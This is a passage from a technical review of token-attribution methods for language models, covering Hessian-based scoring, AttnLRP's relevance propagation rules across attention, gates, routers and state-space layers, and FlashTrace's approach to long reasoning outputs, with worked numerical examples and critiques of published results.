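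- S(i) measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding.
- K(i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.
- β and γ set the balance between curvature and removal.

HETA therefore needs attention weights, second derivatives and a removal run for every token.

The reason for using curvature is that a gradient can be zero even though a larger change would affect the output, as happens at a peak or in a trough. But Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with log(1 + eᶻ) where z is very negative, and curvature doesn't help there because it is also close to zero. At z = −10, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.000045.

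The full table of second derivatives, the Hessian, is too large to store. For a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, it would have 70 trillion entries and take 141 TB. HETA approximates S(i) by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which software can do without writing the Hessian out. Each vector contains random +1s and −1s in token i's entries and zeros elsewhere. HETA then adds up the absolute values of the result's entries for token i and discards the entries for other tokens, which would show how those tokens interact with token i. The curvature term therefore leaves out interactions between different tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues present it as a way to capture interactions.

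The approximation solves the problem of size but still takes many passes. One product with the Hessian takes about as much computation as four forward passes, and the removal run adds one more. With a single random vector per token, 2,048 tokens need the equivalent of about 10,000 forward passes, which would take about 14 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on the GPU assumed earlier. The running example would take four and a half hours. Using more random vectors per token would multiply the time spent on Hessian products, which is most of the total.

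Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA did better than nine other methods at picking out the relevant half of each of 2,000 composite paragraphs. On the Llama model it scored 5.10, compared with 3.78 for the next best method. A method without negative attributions, such as HETA, can score at most 1 under the measure's definition, so the published numbers must be on some other scale.

Memory is also a problem, because FlashAttention supports only one round of differentiation. Its backward pass is a hand-written kernel with no derivative defined, so software that has to differentiate twice falls back on ordinary attention and stores several full matrices. When Givans and colleagues tried this on an 80 GB A100, using one attention layer the size of GPT-2 Small's and four texts at once, they ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens. Their test involved 48 attention matrices, one per head per text,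 compared with 32 for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with a single text.

The FlashBoB kernel (for "backward over backward") extends FlashAttention's approach to the second derivative. This adds two new averages per row, and the second depends on the first. It would take four sweeps through the blocks to compute each average, the results for queries and the results for keys separately. FlashBoB takes two, because the later formulas only multiply each average by a known quantity and subtract the product. The kernel can therefore sum everything else first and subtract these products at the end of the row. Only two numbers per row have to pass from the first sweep to the second.

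On the same layer, FlashBoB handled 262,144 tokens and gave exact results. It was up to 9.4 times as fast as FlashBack, an earlier kernel that also avoids storing the matrix. Givans and colleagues then ran complete second-order training steps on ten models, including some with grouped-query attention and mixtures of experts. The steps ran 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as with the best exact alternative that fitted in memory, and the models could handle texts two to eight times as long.

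Givans and colleagues built FlashBoB for training, but HETA's products with the Hessian use the same operation. A kernel like this would let the four-and-a-half-hour computation for the running example fit in memory, but it wouldn't reduce the number of passes. Scoring the 400 sentences instead of the 8,192 tokens would cut the time to about 13 minutes.

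## Do the propagation rules fit the layers of current models?

Relevance propagation is computationally efficient because it takes a single backward pass and runs with fused attention kernels. The quality of its scores depends on its rules. Unlike an ordinary gradient, which calculus determines, relevance propagation requires people to choose a rule for each kind of operation in the model. If the rules don't suit one of the operations, the software still returns a score for every token, and the scores may look normal.

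### Why plain gradients are noisy

Plain gradients are noisy because a derivative can swing sharply between nearby points. For example, f(x) = x + 0.1 × sin(100x) rises by about 0.95 between x = 0 and x = 1, with small ripples. Its derivative, 1 + 10 × cos(100x), swings between −9 and 11. At x = 0.03 the derivative is about −8.9, so a gradient method would give x a large negative score, even though the output increases with x over longer distances.

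Deep networks apply many non-linear functions in a row, and each can add ripples of this kind. As a result, the gradients at two nearby inputs have less in common as the network gets deeper. Balduzzi and colleagues called this effect "shattered gradients" in 2017.

Achtibat and colleagues measured how badly this affects Llama 2-7B on film reviews. They replaced tokens with zero vectors one by one, once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once with the lowest, and measured faithfulness as the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. Random scores got −0.01, input-times-gradient got 0.12 and AttnLRP got 2.50. But the noise isn't equally bad everywhere, since input-times-gradient did much better than random removal in the tests of Jacobian Scopes.

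Multiplying the input by the gradient produces noisy attributions, and at certain operations their total is also systematically wrong. Propagation rules can correct this error separately for each operation.

### Conservation and the epsilon rule

If the target is a logit of 18, the relevance scores in every layer should also add up to 18. This is the conservation property:

sum of relevance over a layer's inputs = sum of relevance over its outputs

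If conservation holds at every layer, a token's score is its share of the logit. But conservation doesn't determine how the total is divided, so a rule that gave all 18 to the first token would satisfy it too.

For linear layers the usual choice is the epsilon rule, which divides each output's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to that output:

relevance of input i = sum over outputs j of [ w(j, i) × x(i) / (z(j) + ε) ] × relevance of output j

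Here w(j, i) is the weight from input i to output j, and z(j) is the value of output j. Suppose a layer has inputs a = 2 and b = 1 and two outputs, with relevances of 8 and 10:

| Output | Value | Relevance | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a − 2b | 4 | 8 | 6/4 × 8 = 12 | −2/4 × 8 = −4 |
| a + 3b | 5 | 10 | 2/5 × 10 = 4 | 3/5 × 10 = 6 |
| Total | | 18 | 16 | 2 |

The small number ε, which takes the same sign as z(j), limits how large the shares become when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5.99, the output is 0.01, and without ε a relevance of 1 would be split into shares of 600 and −599. An ε of 0.01 halves both shares, but it also absorbs half of the relevance. This loss is negligible for outputs of ordinary size. A bias, which is a constant added to the output, absorbs relevance in the same way.

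In a linear layer, the epsilon rule gives the same result as input-times-gradient, apart from ε, so the two methods differ only at the non-linear operations. LXT can therefore run AttnLRP as a slightly altered gradient calculation.

### Softmax and the products in attention

AttnLRP approximates the softmax in attention by a straight line through the actual input, which is a first-order Taylor expansion, and obtains

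relevance of score i = x(i) × [ R(i) − s(i) × sum of all R ]

where x(i) is the score, s(i) the weight that softmax computes from it, and R(i) the relevance that has arrived at that weight.

In the example "Anna speaks French. Marc speaks Dutch. Anna speaks", suppose a head at the last word gives "French" a score of 2 and "Dutch" a score of 1, and ignore the other words. The attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the relevance arriving at these weights is 1.0 and −0.2, the rule assigns a relevance of 2 × (1.0 − 0.73 × 0.8) = 0.83 to the score for "French" and 1 × (−0.2 − 0.27 × 0.8) = −0.42 to the score for "Dutch". The negative value for "Dutch" makes sense because more attention to "Dutch" would leave less for "French". If both words had the same effect per unit of attention, both scores would get zero relevance, since moving attention between them would change nothing.

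The two results add up to only 0.42 of the 0.8 that arrived, and the rest goes to the constant term of the straight line. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that softmax has a built-in constant, since it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all scores are zero. As a result, AttnLRP's token scores don't add up exactly to the logit.

Earlier methods enforced strict conservation of relevance in the softmax and became unstable. Some passed each weight's relevance straight to its score, and others divided the constant term's share equally among the scores. Both rules can assign relevance to a score of exactly zero, and the epsilon rule in the preceding layer then divides that relevance by a number close to zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both on Llama 2-7B, the relevances reached magnitudes of 10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, the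 relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

AttnLRP's rule has a weakness of its own when a head puts almost all its attention on one token. If that token is "French", s is close to 1 and the bracket is close to zero, so hardly any relevance reaches the scores. The last "Anna" may be why the head attended to "French", but it receives little relevance for this. The values still receive their share, so the relevance doesn't vanish entirely.

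An attention block multiplies weights by values, and the epsilon rule can handle a product only by treating one factor as a fixed weight. If we apply it first to the values and then to the weights, each gets the full relevance instead of half, and the total doubles. This error compounds with depth. For routes that pass through such products in ten layers, the total would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too large, while relevance that travels along the residual stream would stay the same.

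AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half:

relevance of weight(j, i) = sum over entries p of [ weight(j, i) × value(i, p) / (2 × output(j, p) + ε) ] × relevance of output(j, p)

The values get the matching formula, summed over the positions j. The products of queries and keys follow the same rule. An equal split is also the Shapley value if an absent factor is set to zero, because the product is then zero unless all its factors are present. For the neuron with a gate of 3 and a value of 4, the gate and the value each receive 6.

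The answer depends on using zero as the baseline. If we instead compare the neuron with a run in which the gate was 2 and the value was already 4, the product rises from 8 to 12, and the gate caused the whole increase. DeltaTrace divides changes between two runs in this way, so it can give a very different split from AttnLRP for the same neuron.

### Normalisation

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so doubling every entry leaves the result the same. The scores from input times gradient therefore sum to exactly zero over the entries, whatever the target. A linear approximation at the actual input fails for the same reason, with practically all the relevance going to its constant term.

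AttnLRP passes relevance through normalisation unchanged:

relevance of entry i before = relevance of entry i after

This amounts to treating the root mean square as a constant. Ali and colleagues introduced the rule in 2022 as a practical shortcut, and Achtibat and colleagues later derived it from a Taylor expansion around zero. The rule conserves the total and requires no computation.

However, this rule gives a head neither credit nor blame when its large update shrinks every other contribution. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) derives a rule that does pass relevance through the shared scale, but tests it only on image models.

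### Gates and expert routers

A SwiGLU block multiplies SiLU(x · W_gate) by x · W_up. AttnLRP splits the relevance of this product equally between its two factors. It passes relevance through SiLU unchanged, because SiLU has one input and one output per entry. An ordinary gradient would give the wrong amount. At an input of 2, SiLU returns 1.76, but input times gradient gives 2.18, which is 24% too much.

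*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes a rule for LSTMs, the gated recurrent networks common before transformers, that assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Under this rule, a word gets no score for determining whether the gate opens, even though it can matter as much as a word that supplies the signal. One possible defense of the rule is that the signal carries the information and the gate only lets it through.

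The router in a mixture of experts computes

output = sum over chosen experts of [ router weight × expert's output ]

In Mixtral 8x7b, the router weights come from a softmax over the scores of the chosen experts. AttnLRP treats each expert's output times its router weight as another product. Half of the relevance goes back through the expert, and half goes through the router weight and the softmax rule to the router's input. AttnLRP can therefore show which tokens raised a chosen expert's weight. Experts that the router did not choose receive no relevance, so AttnLRP misses their effect, as an ordinary gradient does.

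### What happens when a rule is missing

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, handles several of these operations by treating part of each as constant. In attention, it holds the weights fixed, so relevance flows back only through the values and none reaches the queries and keys. This is a serious omission for the last "Anna", whose main effect may be to direct attention to "French".

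| Operation | Input times gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights × values | Full relevance to each factor | All to the values | Half to each |
| Softmax in attention | Input times derivative | Nothing passes | Input times derivative |
| Normalisation | Scores that cancel to zero | Passes unchanged | Passes unchanged |
| SwiGLU product | Full relevance to each factor | All to the x · W_up factor | Half to each |
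| Router weight × expert's output | Full relevance to each factor | All to the expert | Half to each |

Ali and colleagues didn't discuss gated feed-forward blocks or routers. Achtibat and colleagues filled in the last two rows for CP-LRP themselves, by extending its principle. They then replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's, one type of layer at a time:

| Rules in use | Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
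|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP in gated blocks too | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| AttnLRP in routers too | – | – | 0.96 | – |

The Llama columns show the area between the removal curves. The SQuAD columns cover reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly, and show how often the highest-scoring token was inside the correct answer.

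The same CP-LRP rules found the answer 90% of the time on Flan-T5 but only half the time on Mixtral. Tests on Flan-T5 alone would not have revealed this problem. In one example, Mixtral was asked which country Normandy is in. CP-LRP gave the highest score to "Normandy", while AttnLRP gave it to the correct answer, "France".

Achtibat and colleagues explain the contrast by the number of non-linear operations, and they describe Flan-T5 as having standard attention and plain feed-forward blocks. This can't be the full explanation, because Flan-T5's released configuration specifies a gated feed-forward block. The two tests also differed in that Mixtral ran with 4-bit weights. It answered in full sentences, so its scores are sums over several answer tokens, while Flan-T5 was scored on only the first answer token.

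The comparison within Mixtral is better evidence, because only the rules change while the model and the questions stay the same. But Achtibat and colleagues added the rules in a single order, so the rise from 0.78 to 0.96 may not be what the router rule would contribute by itself. SQuAD accuracy is also an indirect test, since the question was about Normandy and the word "Normandy" may have mattered to the model. The Llama tests don't have this weakness, because they measure how removing the tokens changes the output, and their results also improve at each step.

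Propagation rules fail on vision transformers for a different reason. On the image model ViT-B-16, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 after Achtibat and colleagues switched the linear layers to the gamma rule, which suppresses noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19. Nearly all the improvement came from the rule for linear layers, which caused no visible noise in language models, and hardly any came from the softmax rule.

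A good result on one architecture is therefore weak evidence about another. The remedy is to repeat the tests for each model family, as Jantsch and colleagues did when they checked Layer-wise Target Propagation on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-2 models.

### Relevance that belongs to positions

All these rules pass relevance back to the tokens, but a transformer also uses the order of the tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier methods had overlooked this and that positions should receive relevance of their own.

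The case is clearest in models that add a position vector to each token's embedding at the input. Because the two are added, part of the relevance belongs to the position vector, and reporting only the token's part breaks conservation. In three sizes of the image model DeiT, the position vectors' share was between 9% and 22% of the total relevance.

For Llama's rotary embeddings, Bakish and colleagues treat each rotation as a product of a rotation matrix and a query or key, and apply AttnLRP's equal split:

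1. Propagate relevance back to the rotated queries and keys, as AttnLRP does.
2. In each layer, give half of this relevance to the rotation matrix for that position, and store it there.
3. Send the other half on to the layers below.
4. At the end, add up the positive relevance of each token's embedding and of its position in every layer. This sum is the token's score.

Conservation holds until the last step, which discards all negative scores. The final scores can't show that a word such as "Dutch" counted against the answer.

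Bakish and colleagues built a two-token attention layer to show that the older rules can fail completely. Its query, key and value weights are all zero, its values are a constant b, and only the distance between the tokens affects the attention. The older rules give both tokens a score of zero, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful. But the example leaves out the softmax. With it, the two attention weights would add up to 1 and the output would be b wherever the tokens stood, so zero would be the right score for both.

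The experiments are more convincing. The table shows the error in the model's output while the test restores a text token by token, most relevant first, so lower is better:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word on Wikipedia | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

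Oddly, positions alone do as well as both together on Llama 3, probably because "position" is a slightly misleading name for what the method collects. The relevance stored at a position in layer 20 comes from the queries and keys there, which depend on the text as well as on the rotation. The method therefore also records which places in the text were active in attention at each layer.

The gain on Llama depends on how the method adds up the scores, as well as on assigning relevance to positions. On the film reviews, another of the measures, where higher is better, rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796 with the full method. It fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP, without the separate store for each layer, which lets the method keep only positive contributions.

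It isn't obvious that positions should count when attributing an answer to sentences. If a sentence mattered only because it came first, replacing its words would not affect the answer, but deleting it would move everything else forward and might change the answer a lot. Positional relevance is more useful for questions about order and layout than for finding the source of a fact.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

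LXT needs a modified version of each model family it supports. To avoid this, *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which defines rules for single tensor operations such as additions, multiplications and reshapes. New layers appear every year, but they consist mostly of the same few dozen operations. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 of these operations and applies the rules to the computation graph that PyTorch already builds to calculate gradients.

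The difficulty is that PyTorch stores only what gradients require. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch discards a and b, but a propagation rule needs their sizes to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP gets around this with what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise:

1. On reaching the addition, it creates a placeholder for the missing values and carries on backwards through the graph.
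2. It notes each operation that it passes, until it comes to one with a stored activation.
3. It runs the noted operations forwards from there, which reconstructs a and b.
4. It divides the relevance of c and sends the shares down the path that it has already explored.

Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 models, among them Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B, the speech model Whisper and the state-space model Mamba-130m. DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were a variant of the split operation in Mamba.

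This figure shows that a rule exists, but not that the rule is correct. In Llama's usual code, RMSNorm is a series of elementary steps that ends by multiplying the vector by a scale, and SwiGLU also ends in a multiplication. AttnLRP gives all the relevance to the vector in RMSNorm but splits it equally between the two inputs in SwiGLU, even though both multiplications are the same operation on the graph. A rule based only on the operation can't match AttnLRP in both places, so the method still has to identify the layer.

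Lee and Millan Arias also made choices for each model in their experiments. They set gamma values and skipped the softmax for the vision transformer, and they used AttnLRP's rules for only one of their two text models, Flan-T5-large. DynamicLRP thus saves programming, but someone still has to decide which rules suit the model.

With these settings, DynamicLRP's top token lay in the correct answer for 95% of SQuAD examples with Flan-T5-large and 94% with RoBERTa-large, and the method was as faithful as AttnLRP on the vision transformer. Both text models have under a billion weights. The Llama, Qwen and Mamba models appear only in the coverage check, and none of the 15 models in that check is a mixture of experts.

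The costs on the two image models were moderate:

| Model | Method | Attributions per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| ViT-B-16 | AttnLRP | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B-16 | Input-times-gradient | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG16 | Relevance propagation with the library Zennit | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |

Memory could be a bigger problem on long prompts. DynamicLRP keeps the whole computation graph, so on the running example it would store 32 GB of activations instead of the 3.2 GB that checkpointing allows. Its promises take additional memory. RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, needed 243 promises, and each can hold several tensors. On the running example, a single tensor the size of the residual stream takes 67 MB.

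### State-space layers

Some newer language models replace attention, in all or most layers, with a memory of fixed size. This saves the growing KV cache, but it brings operations for which the transformer rules have no counterpart. Mamba, a state-space model, updates its memory h at each token and then reads from it:

h(t) = A(t) × h(t − 1) + B(t) × x(t)

output(t) = C(t) × h(t)

A(t) controls how much of the old memory the model keeps, B(t) controls what it writes to memory, and C(t) controls what it reads from memory. The model computes all three from the current input, so what it keeps in memory depends on that input.

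Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, looked for the places in Mamba where input-times-gradient breaks conservation, and found three. They fixed each by treating something as constant during the backward pass:

- In SiLU, which is x × σ(x), they hold the factor σ(x) constant.
- In the memory update, they hold A, B and C constant.
- Where a gate multiplies the layer's output, they hold half of the product constant, which halves the relevance and undoes the doubling.

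After these changes, an ordinary input-times-gradient calculation returns the relevance scores, in one forward and one backward pass.

To see what the second fix does, suppose x(1) = 4, x(2) = 1, A(2) = 0.5, and B and C are 1. The memory after the second token is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. MambaLRP gives 2 to the first token and 1 to the second. But the second token also halved the first token's contribution, and it gets no negative score for that. CP-LRP makes the same kind of omission by treating attention weights as fixed.

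Even so, the memory rule mattered most. On film reviews, MambaLRP scored 1.98 with all three rules, 1.94 without the SiLU rule, 1.72 without the gate rule and 0.58 without the memory rule. MambaLRP also did better than the other methods on four text classification tasks with models of 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights. On film reviews with the largest model, it scored 1.16, compared with 0.82 for standard propagation rules, 0.32 for Integrated Gradients and −0.04 for input-times-gradient.

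Treating a factor as constant therefore worked well in Mamba's memory update and badly in Mixtral's router. Conservation doesn't predict this difference, because the total is conserved whether the factor is treated as constant or given a share, and no other principle in these papers predicts it either. Kakati and Puhan tested giving a share to the factors that control the memory in state-space layers, using a method that compares two runs of VMamba, an image model. Their method beat MambaLRP when the test replaced pixels with the average colour, and performed about as well as MambaLRP when the test replaced them with a blurred image.

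MambaLIFT conserved the total up to rounding error. But when Kakati and Puhan intervened on the model's separate mechanisms, the effects didn't add up the way the scores did. Exact conservation shows that the scores sum correctly, but a method can pass that check and still misjudge the effect of changing the model's input or its parts.

### Linear attention, hybrids and sparse attention

Another approach is to rewrite the newer layers as attention, as *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) does for Mamba, RWKV and Griffin. This method unrolls the memory updates into a map that shows how much each token contributes to each later one. In the example above, the map would contain 0.5 from the first token to the second and 1 from the second to itself. Methods such as attention rollout then work as they do on a transformer. But the map covers all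 pairs of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the text's length, which these architectures were designed to avoid.

Hybrid models mix attention layers with memory layers, so they need propagation rules for both. DeltaTrace has rules for attention and for Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention whose memory stores associations between keys and values. At each token, one gate controls how much of the memory to keep, and another controls how strongly to correct the value stored under the current key. A query then reads from the updated memory. DeltaTrace propagates the score from the output of this read back to the query and the memory, and from the memory to the key, the value, both gates and the previous memory state. Unlike MambaLRP, it assigns part of the score to the gates. For Gated DeltaNet layers, it processes the text in chunks and stores the memory only at chunk boundaries.

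Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, with 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 9 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. This is the most relevant result here for current hybrid language models, but it covers only one model, with 9 billion parameters.

In sparse attention layers, each token attends to a selected part of the earlier text instead of all of it. If the selection depends on the content, it raises the same problem as an expert router. A passage that the selector skips gets no relevance in that layer, even if a small change in the question would have made the selector include it. A limited search found no test of propagation rules on a language model with sparse attention, and none on a hybrid that also uses a mixture of experts.

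## What changes when the answer is thousands of tokens long?

The running example's 512-token answer is short for a current reasoning model, which often generates thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers. Suppose a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason takes the same 8,192-token prompt and generates 7,680 tokens of reasoning followed by a 512-token answer. The text is then 16,384 tokens long, and a forward pass over it takes about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.4.

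*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes two difficulties with attributing outputs this long. The computation needed grows with the length of the target times the length of the context, and the reasoning tokens absorb most of the attribution score before it can reach the prompt. The paper's method, FlashTrace, is meant to solve both.

### Does every output token need its own pass?

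If a method explains one token at a time, a target of M tokens requires M attributions, each covering all N tokens of the text. Each gradient attribution with checkpointing takes about 1.7 seconds on the longer example, so explaining all 8,192 tokens the model wrote would take 3.8 hours.

A gradient method can instead take the summed log-probability as its target, as with the 512-token answer earlier. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass gives exactly the sum of the gradients from M separate passes. This takes 2.5 seconds, including the forward passes. The sum is also exact for Integrated Gradients, which only averages gradients. Pan and colleagues write that explaining a 5,000-token generation can take over ten hours. With a summed target, 20 points and a short prompt, Integrated Gradients should take about 13 seconds on the GPU assumed earlier.

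Published counts of the passes AttnLRP needs differ. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, count one backward pass per target token. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* classes AttnLRP as a gradient-based method and counts one forward and one backward pass for such methods if the loss is summed over the whole text. AttnLRP's rules support the lower count. They divide relevance in proportions that the forward pass has already fixed, so starting from several logits at once gives the sum of their separate scores. Removal methods don't need extra passes for additional target tokens either.

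A method still needs a separate pass for each target token if it gives each one its own score, or if it applies a non-linear step to each one before combining the results. Information Flow Routes (IFR), which FlashTrace builds on, does the latter by setting negative contributions to zero for each target token. Pan and colleagues ran all their baselines in a loop over the answer tokens and averaged the scores. The M × N compute figure is therefore accurate for those baselines as they ran them, but not for attribution methods in general.

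Summing loses information. If a sentence raises the log-probability of one figure in the answer by 2 and lowers that of another by 2, its total is zero, even though it influenced both. The total also can't show which part of a long output a source supports. A reasonable compromise is to treat each reasoning step as a separate target. With about 200 steps of 40 tokens each, this would take five or six minutes on the longer example.

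### How reasoning absorbs the score

Suppose the prompt is "Anna was born in 1950. Marc is ten years younger than Anna. Lea is five years older than Marc. When was Lea born?" The model reasons in three steps: Anna was born in 1950, so Marc was born in 1960, so Lea was born in 1955. It then answers "1955". Let us assume that an attribution method divides the credit for each piece of text as follows:

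- The answer gets 90% from step 3 and 10% from the question.
- Step 3 gets 60% from step 2 and 40% from the sentence about Lea.
- Step 2 gets 60% from step 1 and 40% from the sentence about Marc.
- Step 1 gets everything from the sentence about Anna.

If we attribute only the answer, the three facts in the prompt get nothing. To reach them, we have to attribute the reasoning as well, and each further round of attribution is called a hop:

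| | Question | Sentence about Lea | Sentence about Marc | Sentence about Anna | Still on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One hop | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Two hops | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Three hops | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0 |

The scores in the top row are correct. Once the text contains "Lea was born in 1955", deleting the sentence about Anna hardly affects the answer, so leave-one-out would also give that sentence a score near zero. But someone who asks why the model answered "1955" usually also wants to know what led to the reasoning.

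Pan and colleagues measured absorption on a task that requires following a chain of variables through a text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the score rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant prompt tokens among the top-scoring 10% fell from 26% with a direct answer to below 10% with reasoning. These figures come from a single example, so they don't show how common the problem is.

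Absorption can leave the ranking of the prompt tokens intact. If every prompt token lost 90% of its score, their order would stay the same, and we could easily discard the scores on the reasoning and rescale the rest. Absorption distorts the ranking when the answer and the reasoning draw on different parts of the prompt. In the example, rescaling would give the question all the credit.

The simplest remedy is to use the reasoning and the answer together as the target. This takes one backward pass, or the usual number of removal runs, and gives each fact credit for the step that used it. But long reasoning often contains dead ends and corrections, and this target gives them the same weight as the steps that led to the answer.

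### How FlashTrace scores a span

FlashTrace avoids IFR's loop by adding the target tokens together before the non-linear step. For a given target span, it works as follows:

1. Run the model once on the prompt, reasoning and answer, and keep the residual stream at every layer.
2. In each layer, add up the target tokens' vectors after the attention block. Call the total Y.
3. For each earlier token and each head, add up the attention weights that the target tokens give it. Multiply the token's value vector, as projected into the residual stream, by this sum. The result, Z, is what the token contributed to the whole span.
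4. Score the token by how much smaller Y would be without Z, where |Y| is the sum of the absolute values of Y's entries:

score = max(0, |Y| − |Y − Z|)

5. Score the residual connection and the feed-forward block in the same way, turn the layer's scores into shares, and add up the shares over all heads and layers.

For example, suppose two target tokens attend to a source with weights 0.2 and 0.3, and the source's projected value vector is (4, −2). A loop would compute two contributions, (0.8, −0.4) and (1.2, −0.6). FlashTrace adds the weights first and multiplies once, which gives the same total, 0.5 × (4, −2) = (2, −1). If Y is (5, −3), its size is 8. Removing the source leaves (3, −2), which has a size of 5, so the source's score is 8 − 5 = 3.

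This works because a token's value vector is the same whichever later token attends to it. In a model of width D, the loop takes about M × N × D operations per layer and head, while FlashTrace takes N × (M + D). With M = 7,680 reasoning tokens and D = 4,096, FlashTrace needs about 2,700 times fewer operations. Pan and colleagues call the M × N term negligible because it consists of simple additions, but it still grows with the square of the text's length if the prompt and the reasoning grow together.

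Adding the vectors first lets two target tokens with opposite vectors partly cancel out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't see it harm their results. FlashTrace also gives no negative scores. Within one hop, it credits the position that the target tokens read from, even if that position's information came from elsewhere in the prompt.

### From the answer back to the prompt

To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the span calculation with a new target:

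1. Score all earlier tokens with the answer as the target. Call the share that falls on the reasoning ρ₀.
2. Take the reasoning as the new target, with each token weighted by the score it has just received. Tokens in a dead end should get little weight. Call the share that falls on the reasoning this time ρ₁.
3. Multiply the new prompt scores by ρ₀ and add them to the direct ones.
4. For further hops, repeat with the latest weights and multiply by all the shares so far:

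prompt score = direct score + ρ₀ × score from hop 1 + ρ₀ × ρ₁ × score from hop 2 + …

With the shares assumed for Lea's birth year, this formula gives the rows of the table above. Pan and colleagues used one hop in their main experiments. In that example, one hop would find the sentence about Lea but not the ones about Marc and Anna.

All hops use the same forward pass. Pan and colleagues estimate that each hop takes about as much computation as one forward pass, which fits the operation count, but their code is slower than that. With one hop, it took 9.1 seconds on texts of 4,096 tokens, while a forward pass on a text of that length through an 8B model should take about 0.2 seconds on the GPU assumed here.

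Other methods could use the same recursion. For example, a gradient method could take a weighted sum of the reasoning tokens' log-probabilities as its target, requiring one backward pass per hop. It would also need a way to handle reasoning tokens with negative scores.

### How well does it work?

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace mainly on Qwen3-8B, with 100 correctly answered questions per task, or 66 for HotpotQA. The baselines included IFR, AttnLRP and leave-one-out. For the long-context tasks, they used RULER, a benchmark that hides facts or chains of variable assignments in irrelevant text. The table shows what share of the relevant tokens each method placed in its top 10%:

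| Method | Two facts to retrieve | Eight facts | Chain of four variables | Chain of ten variables | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 48% | 8% | 76% | 51% | 38% |
| IFR | 47% | 1% | 25% | 16% | 27% |
| AttnLRP | 22% | 8% | 23% | 17% | 19% |
| Leave-one-out | 39% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 33% |

FlashTrace did far better than the others on chains of variables, where the model must follow one assignment to the next. With eight facts to retrieve, every method did worse than a random ranking, which would find 10%. A likely reason is that the question names eight items and receives much of the score. All these texts were only 1,024 tokens long, so the results are little guide to performance on long prompts. In a further test on HotpotQA, FlashTrace still outperformed IFR and AttnLRP at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

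Pan and colleagues tested attribution methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions. They deleted the top-ranked prompt tokens and measured how fast the probability of the model's response fell. Lower scores are better. FlashTrace scored 0.348 on MATH and 0.128 on MorehopQA, against 0.354 and 0.146 for IFR. The gap on MATH was wider with Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.391 against 0.435. The comparison somewhat favours FlashTrace, because the test measures the probability of the reasoning and answer together, while the baselines explained only the answer.

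The recursion had little effect. On MorehopQA, the deletion score was 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one hop and 0.133 with three. A second measure, which also compares the size of the scores with the size of the effects, improved from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop but returned to 0.209 with three. Pan and colleagues write that one hop significantly improves faithfulness, but these figures don't support that. Nearly all the improvement over IFR on this task came from adding up the target tokens first. Recursion might matter more for chains of variables, but the ablation covers only MorehopQA.

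Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately. The exhaustive version scored 0.116 on MorehopQA and took 11.2 seconds, while FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds. Summing the span loses some accuracy but takes 94% less time.

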